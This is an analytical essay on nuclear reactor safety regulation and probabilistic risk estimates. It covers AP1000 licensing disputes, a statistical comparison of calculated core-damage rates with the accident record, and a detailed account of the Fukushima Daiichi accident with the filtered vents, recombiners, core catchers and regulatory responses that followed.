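Arnold Gundersen, a nuclear executive turned critic, objected that moisture could corrode the steel and that the openings would let any leak straight out. Westinghouse answered that inspectors would find corrosion long before it mattered. Gundersen pointed to the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors in 2009 found that corrosion had already gone through the containment's metal.

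John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, raised a different objection. The shield building consists of prefabricated steel and concrete modules. The type used for about 60 per cent of the walls failed a strength test in the code that Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed to apply. The failure suggested that this type was too brittle. Westinghouse could not complete another of the code's tests because its facilities were too limited.

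The NRC replied that the failed test in the code was not written for modules of this kind, and that earthquakes would mostly load the walls in a different direction. It argued that computer models with conservative margins could replace the missing test. Ma answered that a new design called for more caution, and that nobody could know which values were conservative without the understanding the test was supposed to provide. The NRC approved the design, saying it had no basis for rejecting the analysis without specific evidence that the results were materially wrong.

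Downer and Ramana conclude that the NRC settled these disputes by procedure because evidence could not settle them. Their argument is convincing for corrosion, since no one can know how careful maintenance crews will be decades from now. It is less convincing for the missing strength test, which a larger laboratory could presumably have run, so some of the uncertainty came from limited time and money.

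Neither dispute shows that the figure of 2.4 million years is wrong, and Downer and Ramana accept that the AP1000 may be safer than other reactors. But they also argue that whatever makes the reliability of reactors unknowable should also make reactors unreliable, which doesn't follow. A structure can be much stronger than anyone has proved. The model containments at Sandia, for example, withstood pressures well above those they were designed for, even though analysts misjudged where and when some of them would leak.

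### Why airliners are different

Aviation regulators officially use the same method, testing parts and multiplying the results. The safety record of most airliners has matched the predictions, although Downer's argument implies that the method should not work for aviation either.

He argues that the predictions really come from experience. Airlines fly large fleets of nearly identical aircraft for millions of hours, and manufacturers change the design slowly. When a new model arrives, the regulator in effect starts from its predecessors' record and asks whether the changes could make that record worse. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them. They also learn from crashes. After two Comet airliners were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of the windows, a weakness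 that pressure tests had missed. Later aircraft have rounded windows.

Aircraft that depart from this pattern have done less well. Downer's example is Concorde, which had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far higher rate than that of ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence, though, because an aircraft that averaged one crash per million flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

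The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, a technology new to large airliners, are a better example. Boeing estimated that they would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. According to Raju, it happened twice in 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Reactors are few and varied. The industry has built several basic types, each in successive generations, and adapts individual plants to their sites. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

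Pumps, valves and diesel generators have long service records in reactors too, and plants lose outside power often enough for analysts to count the events, so the contrast is a little too sharp. Evidence is missing for rare combinations of failures and for causes that disable everything together, which often dominate the final figure.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Indian officials cited their country's history as proof of safety when its reactors had run for, by Raju's count, 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Even if those reactors damaged a core once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of getting through that period without an accident.

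### Defending the figures after Fukushima

Before 2011, a common estimate was that an operating reactor would have a severe accident once in 100,000 years. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks how confidence in such figures survived the accident, and finds four arguments in what officials, experts and journalists wrote afterwards:

- The assessment had not failed, because the tsunami was larger than anything in the plant's design basis.
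- The failure had no bearing on other plants, because the reactors were old or Japanese regulation was unusually poor.
- The calculations were sound, but people had broken the rules.
- The calculations had been wrong, but experts had now corrected them.

Downer answers several of these in a later paper, *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014). It notes that geologists knew a similar tsunami had struck the area in 869, and that their data suggested one came about every thousand years. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would fall well inside the design basis under either Licensing Modernization or DG-1454. The tsunami exceeded the plant's design basis because the people who set it had chosen too small a wave.

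Japan was not the only country to underestimate natural hazards. In August 2011 an earthquake exceeded the design assumptions of the North Anna plant in Virginia. Reports of operator error and misconduct come from every country with nuclear power and a free press, so an assessment that assumes perfect compliance with the rules is unrealistic.

Anyone who argues that accidents at old reactors are irrelevant to new ones because the designs were old also has to disregard the many years in which old reactors ran safely.

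Downer is less persuasive about correction, since learning from failures is what he admires in aviation. Correcting the tsunami estimate makes the next assessment better. But the nuclear industry has far fewer failures to learn from than aviation, and fixing one mistake tells us little about how many others remain.

### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

Raju compares the calculated figures with the accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counts eight that had suffered core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). That is about one case of core damage for every 1,900 reactor-years.

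If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly n of them:

P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) ÷ n!

Here μ is the expected number of accidents, and n! is n multiplied by every whole number below it. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.15. The chance of none is 86 per cent, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 180 billion. At 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 1.5, and the chance of eight or more is still only about 1 in 5,900.

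Raju's count of accidents is open to challenge. The 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel, the 1980 accident there melted the fuel in a single channel, and Greifswald had a partial meltdown soon after it started up. All three were much less severe than Chernobyl. The Poisson formula also assumes that accidents are independent, but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Raju objects to counting those as one accident, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. That is right for estimating the average rate per reactor, but counting them once fits the formula's assumption of independence better.

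| Accidents included | Number | Chance of at least that many if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reactors | 8 | 1 in 180 billion | 1 in 5,900 |
| All, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 220 |
| Without Saint-Laurent and Greifswald | 5 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 54 |
| Without them, and with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5 |

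Even the count most favourable to the industry therefore makes a rate of 1 in 100,000 hard to believe for the reactors that have run so far. The NRC's goal for core damage, 1 in 10,000, is consistent with that count but not with Raju's.

Later experience has done little to change this. Watt-Logic, a British energy blog that supports nuclear power, counts three major accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years and cites this as evidence of safety. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more major accidents in that time would still be only about 1 in 1,100.

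The record on releases is different. Raju counts Three Mile Island among five large releases, although very little iodine-131 escaped there. If it is left out and Fukushima is counted as one event, two remain. The NRC's goal for large releases is 1 in a million a year. If reactors met that goal, the chance of two or more large releases would be about 1 in 9,000. If Chernobyl is also left out, because it lacked a strong containment building, only Fukushima remains, and the chance of at least one large release would be about 1.5 per cent. One release is poor support for the goal, but it is much weaker evidence against it than two.

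Pooling old and new reactors is a more serious problem. Raju was testing manufacturers' figures for new designs, such as one core-damage accident in 1.4 million years for the EPR. To allow for progress, he repeated the calculation with an accident rate that fell steadily, by up to a factor of 50, as the industry gained experience. With Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability that the EPR's figure was right rose from about 3 in a billion billion to 1 in 100 billion.

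That result depends heavily on the limit of 50. Going from the historical rate of about 1 in 2,500 (with Fukushima counted once) to 1 in 1.4 million would require an improvement of about 560 times, which Raju's assumption makes almost impossible from the start. He shows convincingly that the manufacturers' figures do not describe the existing fleet, but his test is of little use for judging whether a new design is hundreds of times safer. The fleet's record does not support that claim either, so the claim rests on the same kind of calculation that gave 1 in 100,000 for older reactors.

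Raju also infers from the behavior of foreign suppliers that they did not believe their own figures. India's 2010 liability law let a plant's operator recover some of the compensation for an accident from suppliers of faulty equipment, and it capped the total at about 25 billion rupees. At one accident in 10 million years, a fair insurance premium for that whole sum would be 2,500 rupees a year, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept the liability. They may also have refused because they feared that a future government would ignore the cap.

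### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it is not. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

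The same can be done for a reactor. Suppose the calculated rate of core damage is 1 in a million a year, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the true rate is 1 in 2,500, close to the historical record. Then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/2,500 = about 5/1,000,000 per year.

| Calculated rate | Chance of a serious mistake | Combined rate |
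|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 244,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 715,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,700 |

Cutting the plant's calculated failure rate tenfold lowers the combined rate by only 18 per cent, while making a serious mistake ten times less likely lowers it by 72 per cent. For a modest claim such as 1 in 10,000, the possibility of a mistake hardly matters.

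Nobody knows how often safety analyses contain serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They consider one slip per 1,000 simple calculations plausible. At that rate, an analysis with 100 such calculations would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one slip. Most slips would be harmless, and regulators check a reactor's safety analysis more closely than reviewers check most papers. But the error may also be in the model, as with the trapped water at the DC Cook plant, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal it.

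Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate close to zero is mistaken, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other value is higher. They add that a second, independent argument helps, because both arguments are less likely to be wrong than one alone. A containment building can provide that second argument, but only if the mistake that led to the core damage would not also make the building fail.

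### Margins, comparisons and the cost of doubt

Engineers have long dealt with possible mistakes by adding margin, as the NRC did in its answer to Ma. The LOFT tests of emergency cooling and most of the Sandia tests support this answer. Margin works best when engineers know in which direction an error would be dangerous. It does little against a failure they left out of their analysis. For example, a thicker wall does not help if someone has left a valve open.

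Too many pessimistic assumptions can also make a result meaningless. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Break With Reality* criticises a simplified risk method in the guidance for the proposed Part 53. According to the institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, the method assumed that a reactor would have its worst possible accident every year for 40 years, that it would be repaired each time, and that the neighbours would never move away. Such an analysis cannot help a designer decide which realistic accidents call for more protection.

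Another defence is that risk figures are for comparing designs, not for predicting accidents. Downer and Ramana report that the NRC's own specialists prefer to describe them this way in private. If an analyst underestimates the risks of two valve arrangements by the same factor of ten, the safer one still has the lower figure.

Comparing estimates is less dependable when the designs have different unknowns, as with a reactor that has pumps and one cooled by natural air flow. Westinghouse has given two core-damage figures for the AP1000, 4.2 and 5.1 in 10 million a year, against 7.1 for the EPR. Those differences are far too small to rank the two reactors. The absolute value also matters, because regulators compare the figures with fixed goals, such as the NRC's 1 in 10,000 a year.

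The remaining objection is that protecting against every doubt has too many drawbacks. Britain's ageing gas-cooled reactors have cores of graphite bricks, with channels that the control rods drop through. The graphite cracks with age. According to the blog Watt-Logic, the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires the operator, EDF, to show that every rod would go in during an earthquake of a strength expected only once in 10,000 years. The blog says that about 12 of the 80 rods are enough to shut a reactor down and that two independent backup systems could also do it. It argues that the requirement could force the Torness and Heysham 2 plants to close early for no real gain in safety, and that losing their electricity would carry its own risks, including blackouts.

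If the rods failed independently, the blog would clearly be right. Even if each rod had a 50 per cent chance of sticking, the chance that fewer than 12 would go in would be about 1 in 100 billion. But an earthquake that shifted cracked bricks could distort many channels at once, just as one wave disabled 12 diesel generators. The 68 spare rods might then provide very little extra protection.

The backup systems matter more. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the analysis of the graphite is badly wrong and that too few rods would go in during the earthquake. If the backups would then fail once in 100 times, the reactor would fail to shut down at a rate of

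1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per year.

If the distorted core also stopped the backups from working, the rate would be 1 in 100,000. The case for relaxing the rule depends on the backups working in a core too distorted for the rods. Watt-Logic calls the backups independent but gives no evidence that they would work in those conditions.

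## Providing for failures outside the design basis

The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi but did not break open the containments. The flooding left the operators unable to cool either the cores or the containments. Over the next four days the pressure in three containments rose well above the design value, and all three leaked.

### The flood and the loss of cooling

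An earthquake at 14:46 on March 11 shut down the three reactors that were running and cut the plant off from the grid. The diesel generators started as designed. The shaking at Unit 2 was about 25 per cent stronger than the unit's design value, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011), which the US industry body INPO compiled with the owner's help. The American Nuclear Society found no evidence that the shaking made any safety equipment fail.

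The plant had far less margin against flooding. Its design basis tsunami was 5.7 metres high, but at least one wave reached 14 to 15 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 is 10 metres above the sea, so water up to 5 metres deep surrounded the buildings. It poured into basements that held generators and switchgear, the cabinets that distribute electricity. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator above ground, but the switchgear for both was below ground. By 15:41 the four units had no alternating current. Units 1 and 2 had also lost their battery power, which should have lasted eight hours.

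Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity. The operators had been switching the system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it happened to be off when the power failed. They then needed battery power to open its valves from the control room. The water level may have begun to fall below the top of the core about three hours after the earthquake, and no water reached the core for some 14 hours.

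Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on steam from the reactor, and these lasted much longer. Unit 3 lost its last one at 02:42 on March 13, about 36 hours after shutdown, and Unit 2 lost its pump after about 70 hours. But the pumps discharged their used steam into a pool of water inside the containment, and nothing was cooling the pool.

### Pressure in a small containment

All three reactors had the Mark I containment, an American design. A steel vessel shaped like a light bulb surrounds the reactor, and large pipes connect it to a ring-shaped chamber partly filled with water. Steam from a broken pipe bubbles through the water and condenses, so the containment can be much smaller than one that has to hold all the steam as gas.

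This works only while the water is cool enough to condense the steam. By March 14 the pool at Unit 2 had reached about 149 °C. Hydrogen from overheated cladding does not condense. At 130 °C, the 880 kilograms of hydrogen in the earlier example would add only 0.24 bar to a building of 60,000 cubic metres. In a containment with an assumed 6,000 cubic metres of gas space, it would add 2.4 bar, more than half the design pressure of any of the three units.

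INPO's preliminary figures give these peaks, measured here above atmospheric pressure:

| Unit | Design pressure | Highest recorded | Multiple of design | First successful venting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 bar | 7.4 bar, 02:30 on March 12 | 1.7 | About 14:30 on March 12 |
| 2 | 3.8 bar | 6.5 bar, 23:44 on March 14 | 1.7 | None |
| 3 | 3.8 bar | 5.4 bar, 09:10 on March 13 | 1.4 | Soon after 09:00 on March 13 |

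None of Sandia's large models leaked seriously at such low multiples, but the researchers had tested them cold, whereas the containments at Fukushima stayed hot for many hours. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that Unit 3 leaked at the removable upper head, where the seal material had deteriorated and left gaps. At Unit 1, the pressure began to fall before anyone had managed to open a vent, and radiation rose at the site boundary at about the same time. Modro (2015), in slides for the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists all three containment vessels as breached.

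### Trying to vent

Operators can keep an overpressurised containment from failing by opening a pipe from it to the plant's exhaust stack. After core damage this releases radioactive gas, so under TEPCO's procedures they had to wait until the pressure approached twice the maximum operating value.

Workers at Unit 1 had no pressure reading until 23:50, when they connected the gauge to a small generator. It showed 5 bar, already above the design value. Shortly after midnight the site superintendent ordered preparations for venting, but the staff had no procedure for working the valves without power. The government wanted to announce the venting at a press conference at 03:00. TEPCO then waited for nearby residents to leave, and received confirmation of the evacuation at 09:03.

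Two operators opened the first valve by hand, and each received about 25 millisieverts. A second team turned back from the next valve because the radiation was too strong. One member received 106 millisieverts, above the emergency limit of 100. Workers finally opened a different valve with an air compressor they had found in a subcontractor's office. Gas began to flow at about 14:30, almost 24 hours after the earthquake.

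The delay also kept water out of the core. The reactor and its containment had reached the same pressure, and the fire engine could barely pump against it. In the first few hours it delivered less than 38 litres a minute on average. Boiling away 38 litres a minute, starting at 20 °C, removes about 1.6 megawatts of heat. Unit 1's decay heat was by then roughly 7 megawatts, or half of one per cent of the 1,380 megawatts it could produce at full power. After the venting, the flow rose to about 190 litres a minute, enough to remove 8 megawatts if all of it reached the core.

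At Unit 2, another obstacle was the vent pipe's rupture disk, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and prevents accidental venting. The disk needed 4.27 bar to burst, more than the containment's design pressure of 3.8 bar. When operators first had the valves open, the pressure was too low to burst the disk. An explosion at Unit 3 then closed one of the valves, and they never managed to vent. At about 06:00 on March 15, workers heard a loud noise near the ring-shaped chamber, and by late morning the containment had lost most of its pressure.

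Venting at Unit 3 worked at first, but TEPCO reports that the valves were very hard to keep open. Many later pressure drops do not match the times when workers opened the valves, so some of the gas was probably escaping by other routes.

### Hydrogen outside the containment

The containments at Fukushima held nitrogen instead of air, so hydrogen could not burn inside them. But the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings, which were full of air. The NRC also requires nitrogen in Mark I containments in the United States.

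Unit 1's building exploded at 15:36 on March 12. The debris damaged a one-tonne power cable that forty workers had finished laying six minutes earlier to restore pumps at Unit 2. Unit 3's building exploded at 11:01 on March 14, damaging fire engines and hoses and stopping the supply of seawater. Unit 4's building exploded the next morning, although its reactor contained no fuel. Unit 4 shared exhaust pipes with Unit 3, and dampers in the pipes had opened when the power failed. Later surveys showed that Unit 4's filters were most radioactive on the side nearest Unit 3, which suggests that gas had flowed backwards from Unit 3. Unit 2's building did not explode, probably because the blast at Unit 1 had knocked open a panel in its wall and let the hydrogen out.

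Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated that the accident had released radioactive material equivalent to about 17 million curies of iodine-131 into the air by April 5. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

### Filtered vents and recombiners

When operators vent gas, they accept a small release to save the structure. A filtered vent passes the gas through a tank of water, a bed of sand or a mat of metal fibres before it reaches the stack. An early report on the accident, described by Claims Journal (2011), noted that the vents had no filters.

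In the earlier calculation, a melted core broke the building open and half the air escaped, carrying 8 million curies of iodine-131. If operators instead release half the air through a filter that catches 99 per cent of the iodine, 80,000 curies escape. The filter does not stop noble gases, and some iodine compounds are hard to catch.

With a filtered vent, designers no longer have to assume that someone will restore cooling before pressure breaks the containment. They still have to assume that the valves will open in time and that the gas will leave through the filter instead of a failed seal. A rupture disk set to burst at a low pressure could open the vent without operators, but it might also cause an unnecessary release.

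Hydrogen recombiners use a catalyst to combine hydrogen with oxygen and form water. According to the NRC's history of reactor regulation, early recombiners could handle the hydrogen from only a little fuel damage. Many plants now have passive versions, in which the heat of the reaction draws gas past the catalyst without electricity. Igniters, which burn off hydrogen before it can build up, normally need electricity.

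The passive versions are slow, though. Suppose a building has 40 of them and each removes 5 kilograms an hour. If a damaged core produces 880 kilograms of hydrogen in one hour, about 680 remain. In the 60,000-cubic-metre building used earlier, this is about 4 per cent of the gas while steam fills the building. Using sprays to condense the steam and lower the pressure can then make a fire more likely, because it raises the hydrogen's share to about 12 per cent, well above the 7.9 per cent that burned at Three Mile Island.

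With recombiners, designers no longer have to assume that emergency cooling will keep hydrogen production within the 1 per cent limit. But recombiners need oxygen, so they can do little in a containment full of nitrogen, and they protect only the rooms they are in.

### Core catchers and passive cooling

Some modern reactors have a core catcher under the vessel. In the EPR, molten fuel that escapes the vessel collects in a pit, melts through a plug and spreads over a floor of about 170 square metres. Water then flows in by gravity to cool it. In a round pit 5 metres across, the same material would be nearly nine times as deep and much harder to cool, because the heat would have further to travel.

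A core catcher removes the need to assume that emergency cooling will keep the core inside the vessel. Its designers must still assume that the fuel will melt through the plug and spread as it did in their experiments, which used far less material. Cooling the molten fuel also makes steam, so the plant must still remove heat from the building, which in the EPR eventually requires pumps.

The AP1000's passive cooling removes decay heat even through a complete loss of power. But the water has to flow, the air openings have to stay clear, and someone has to refill the roof tank after about three days. A passive system can fail if such conditions aren't met. The cooling system at Fukushima's Unit 1 needed no pumps, but shut valves made it useless.

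### Portable pumps and generators

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every US nuclear plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanent sources of electricity. Owners bought portable pumps and generators, fitted connection points for them, and set up two national depots that can send more.

These measures remove the assumption that permanent power will return within a few hours, but they rely heavily on people and time. The tsunami damaged one of Fukushima's three fire engines, and earthquake damage to a road cut off another. Workers had to break through a gate to bring the third to Unit 1. The water tank there had only one hose connection, so they had to stop pumping whenever they refilled it. At Unit 2, a fire engine ran out of fuel just when the reactor's pressure had fallen low enough for it to pump water in. Even a well-prepared crew might not have connected a pump to Unit 1 before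 the water fell below the top of its core. The IAEA therefore recommends using permanent systems for actions needed soon after an accident begins.

Portable equipment also has to survive the event that makes it necessary. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2015), a proposed rule, would have required plant owners to protect it against newly calculated floods and earthquakes. A majority of the commissioners dropped that provision from the final rule in 2019 and left the matter to reviews of individual plants.

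### Designing for a melted core

A major cause of the Fukushima disaster was a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable", according to an IAEA report described in *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015). A revision of the IAEA's own standards, drafted before the accident and published in 2012, introduced "design extension conditions", a category of accidents that are worse than design basis accidents but that designers must still provide for.

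Failures outside a nuclear plant's design basis are of two kinds: those in which several things fail but the fuel stays largely intact, as in a blackout that the plant survives, and those in which the core melts. IAEA guidance from 2016 says that designers must assume a melted core whatever they have done to prevent one, and that a low probability does not justify leaving the containment unprotected. US regulators had dropped a similar requirement from their draft criteria in 1967.

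The rules are looser for failures outside the design basis. Designers may use realistic calculations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, and the equipment may belong to a lower safety class. The equipment does not have to meet the single failure criterion, so one pump may be enough where a design basis accident would require two.

There are good reasons to use realistic calculations for this equipment. It supplements the ordinary safety systems, and conservative rules might make it so expensive that regulators would not require it at all. Realistic calculations also give operators a better idea of what to expect. But the same guidance says that uncertainties are likely to be much larger once the core has melted. Designers therefore use their least cautious methods for core melts, even though these are the accidents they understand least, and have to trust that the few they analyse cover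 the others.

Design extension conditions also exclude the kind of event that began the accident at Fukushima. The IAEA defines them as states of the plant, such as a blackout, so a flood larger than the design flood is not one. A separate requirement calls for equipment that is ultimately necessary to prevent a large release to have an "adequate margin" against such hazards, without specifying how much. IAEA guidance on containments recommends housing this equipment above the calculated flood level or protecting it with features such as watertight doors. The ground at Fukushima was more than 4 metres above the calculated level, and the plant still flooded. Even a plant that follows the guidance therefore depends on the flood estimate being roughly right.

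Countries have adopted the idea differently. Canada's regulator followed the IAEA, and *Guidelines for Implementing Design Extension Conditions Due to Seismic Hazards* also applies the category to earthquakes. In the United States, a task force proposed something similar after Fukushima, but the NRC's commissioners rejected a new category of "design-basis extension" events. They kept separate rules for specific problems, such as the order on portable equipment. These rules are easier to enforce, but they cover only problems someone has already noticed.

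### Ruling out the accidents no building could survive

Some accidents would be too violent for any practical containment, and others would bypass it. The IAEA requires "practical elimination" of these accidents, which means designers must show that each is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The requirement covers any accident sequence that could cause an early release, which would leave people nearby too little time to protect themselves, or a large release, for which limited evacuation and sheltering would not be enough.

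The 2016 guidance lists the main candidates:

- sudden failure of a large component, such as the reactor vessel, or a runaway chain reaction
- a hydrogen detonation, a large steam explosion or a spray of molten fuel that heats the containment's air
- molten fuel eating through the floor, or a slow rise in pressure that nobody can stop
- a core melt with the containment open or bypassed, for instance through a broken steam generator tube
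- severe damage to used fuel in a storage pool.

Under the guidance, new designs should include physical measures against each sequence as well as keep the calculated total frequency of large or early releases from causes inside the plant below 1 in a million a year. The target applies to the total because the frequencies of individual sequences add up. Ten sequences, each with a frequency of 1 in 5 million a year, would together have a frequency of 1 in 500,000 a year, twice the target.

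Claiming that an event is physically impossible is stronger than claiming that it is extremely unlikely, but engineers can seldom do so, and they must specify carefully where the event is impossible. At Fukushima, nitrogen made an explosion nearly impossible inside the containments, but hydrogen exploded outside them. The claim that an event is extremely unlikely rests on the same kind of estimate that proved so hard to verify for core damage. The guidance recommends treating some natural hazards separately because designers may be unable to show that a disastrous event is rarer than 1 in a million a year.

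Practical elimination can also be misused, as the IAEA warns. If a designer declares a sequence eliminated, nobody has to build anything to withstand it. The vessel manufacturer made much the same claim in 1965 with the phrase "reduced to zero".

### One failure in ten

The NRC has a numerical goal for containments in new reactor designs. Since the early 1990s it has wanted the conditional containment failure probability to be no more than about 1 in 10. If severe core damage happens once in 100,000 years, the frequency of an accident in which containment also fails is

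1/100,000 per year × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

With 400 such reactors in the world, one would suffer severe core damage about once in 250 years, and that damage would lead to a containment failure about once in 2,500 years. Older containments may do much worse. Harold Denton, then the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told an industry meeting in 1986 that a Mark I containment had something like a 90 per cent chance of failing if the core melted. At that rate, a containment would fail at one of the 400 reactors about once in 280 years, so the containments would provide almost no extra protection.

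The goal requires the containment to reduce the risk of a release tenfold, however often core damage actually occurs. If core damage occurred once in 2,500 reactor-years, close to the historical record, containment would fail once in 25,000 reactor-years. The goal's main advantage over one for large releases alone is that it doesn't depend on the estimated frequency of core damage. A designer could meet a goal for large releases on paper by combining a very low estimate with a weak containment building.

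A ratio can also mislead. Suppose a plant has ten core-damage accidents in a million years and its containment fails in one of them. The owner then adds a cooling system that prevents eight of the nine accidents the containment would have survived.

| | Core damage, per million years | Containment failures, per million years | Chance that containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1 | 10% |
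| After | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The plant is safer after the change because fewer cores melt and releases are no more common, but it now misses the goal by a wide margin. Partly for this reason, the NRC treats the figure as a guide and also accepts a physical test: the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. Unit 3 at Fukushima reached its peak pressure about five hours after its core started to uncover.

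The 1 in 10 limit is also an average over all core-damage accidents, so it can hide a single event that both damages the core and disables the containment. If one such accident in ten begins with a flood that also disables the containment's cooling, those floods account for every containment failure the limit allows, and the building must survive all other core-damage accidents to meet it. An analyst who underestimates the flood will get both the frequency of core damage and the containment's chance of failure wrong.

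### Who requires filters

In 1985 Sweden became the first country to fit a filtered vent to a power reactor, at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. By the end of the decade all Swedish reactors had one. Swedish rules aim to prevent lasting contamination of land, and limit the release to about 0.1 per cent of the caesium in a core the size of Barsebäck's. France chose sand-bed filters, and Germany and Switzerland installed filters after Chernobyl. Japan's 2013 rules required filtered vents before boiling-water reactors could restart, but gave plants with larger containments more time.

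From 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pressed owners of Mark I plants to install stronger vent pipes, but without filters. In 2012 its staff recommended filters for about 30 reactors with Mark I or similar Mark II containments. The commissioners instead ordered vents that would work during a core melt, and in 2015 they dropped plans for a rule on filtering.

The case against the filters was partly about their cost, which the staff put at roughly $15 million a reactor. The staff conceded that the benefits they could quantify were worth less than that. The industry argued that pumping water onto the molten fuel would do more good, since it would protect the containment and trap radioactive particles. Gas vented from a Mark I's ring-shaped chamber has also already bubbled through a large pool, which catches much of the radioactive material. The staff calculated that even without a filter,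 the cancer risk to people near these plants was well below the NRC's safety goals.

Supporters of filters answered that those goals cover deaths but not the loss of land and homes. A pool close to boiling traps less radioactive material than a cool one, and operators may have to vent from the upper part of the containment, bypassing the pool, as operators tried to do at Unit 2. Pumping in water depends on crew and equipment that a severe accident may already have overwhelmed. The staff relied on defence in depth, whose benefit they could not quantify in their cost calculation.

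Whether a filter is worth its cost depends mainly on how often cores melt. A reactor with 25 years left to run and a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year has a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever needing the filter. A $15 million filter would then have to prevent $60 billion of harm in that accident to pay for itself. If the core-damage frequency is 1 in 2,500 a year, the chance is 1 in 100, and the filter would have to prevent only $1.5 billion of harm. Japan's government has put the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, though a filter would not have saved the reactors or prevented the leaks through failed seals.
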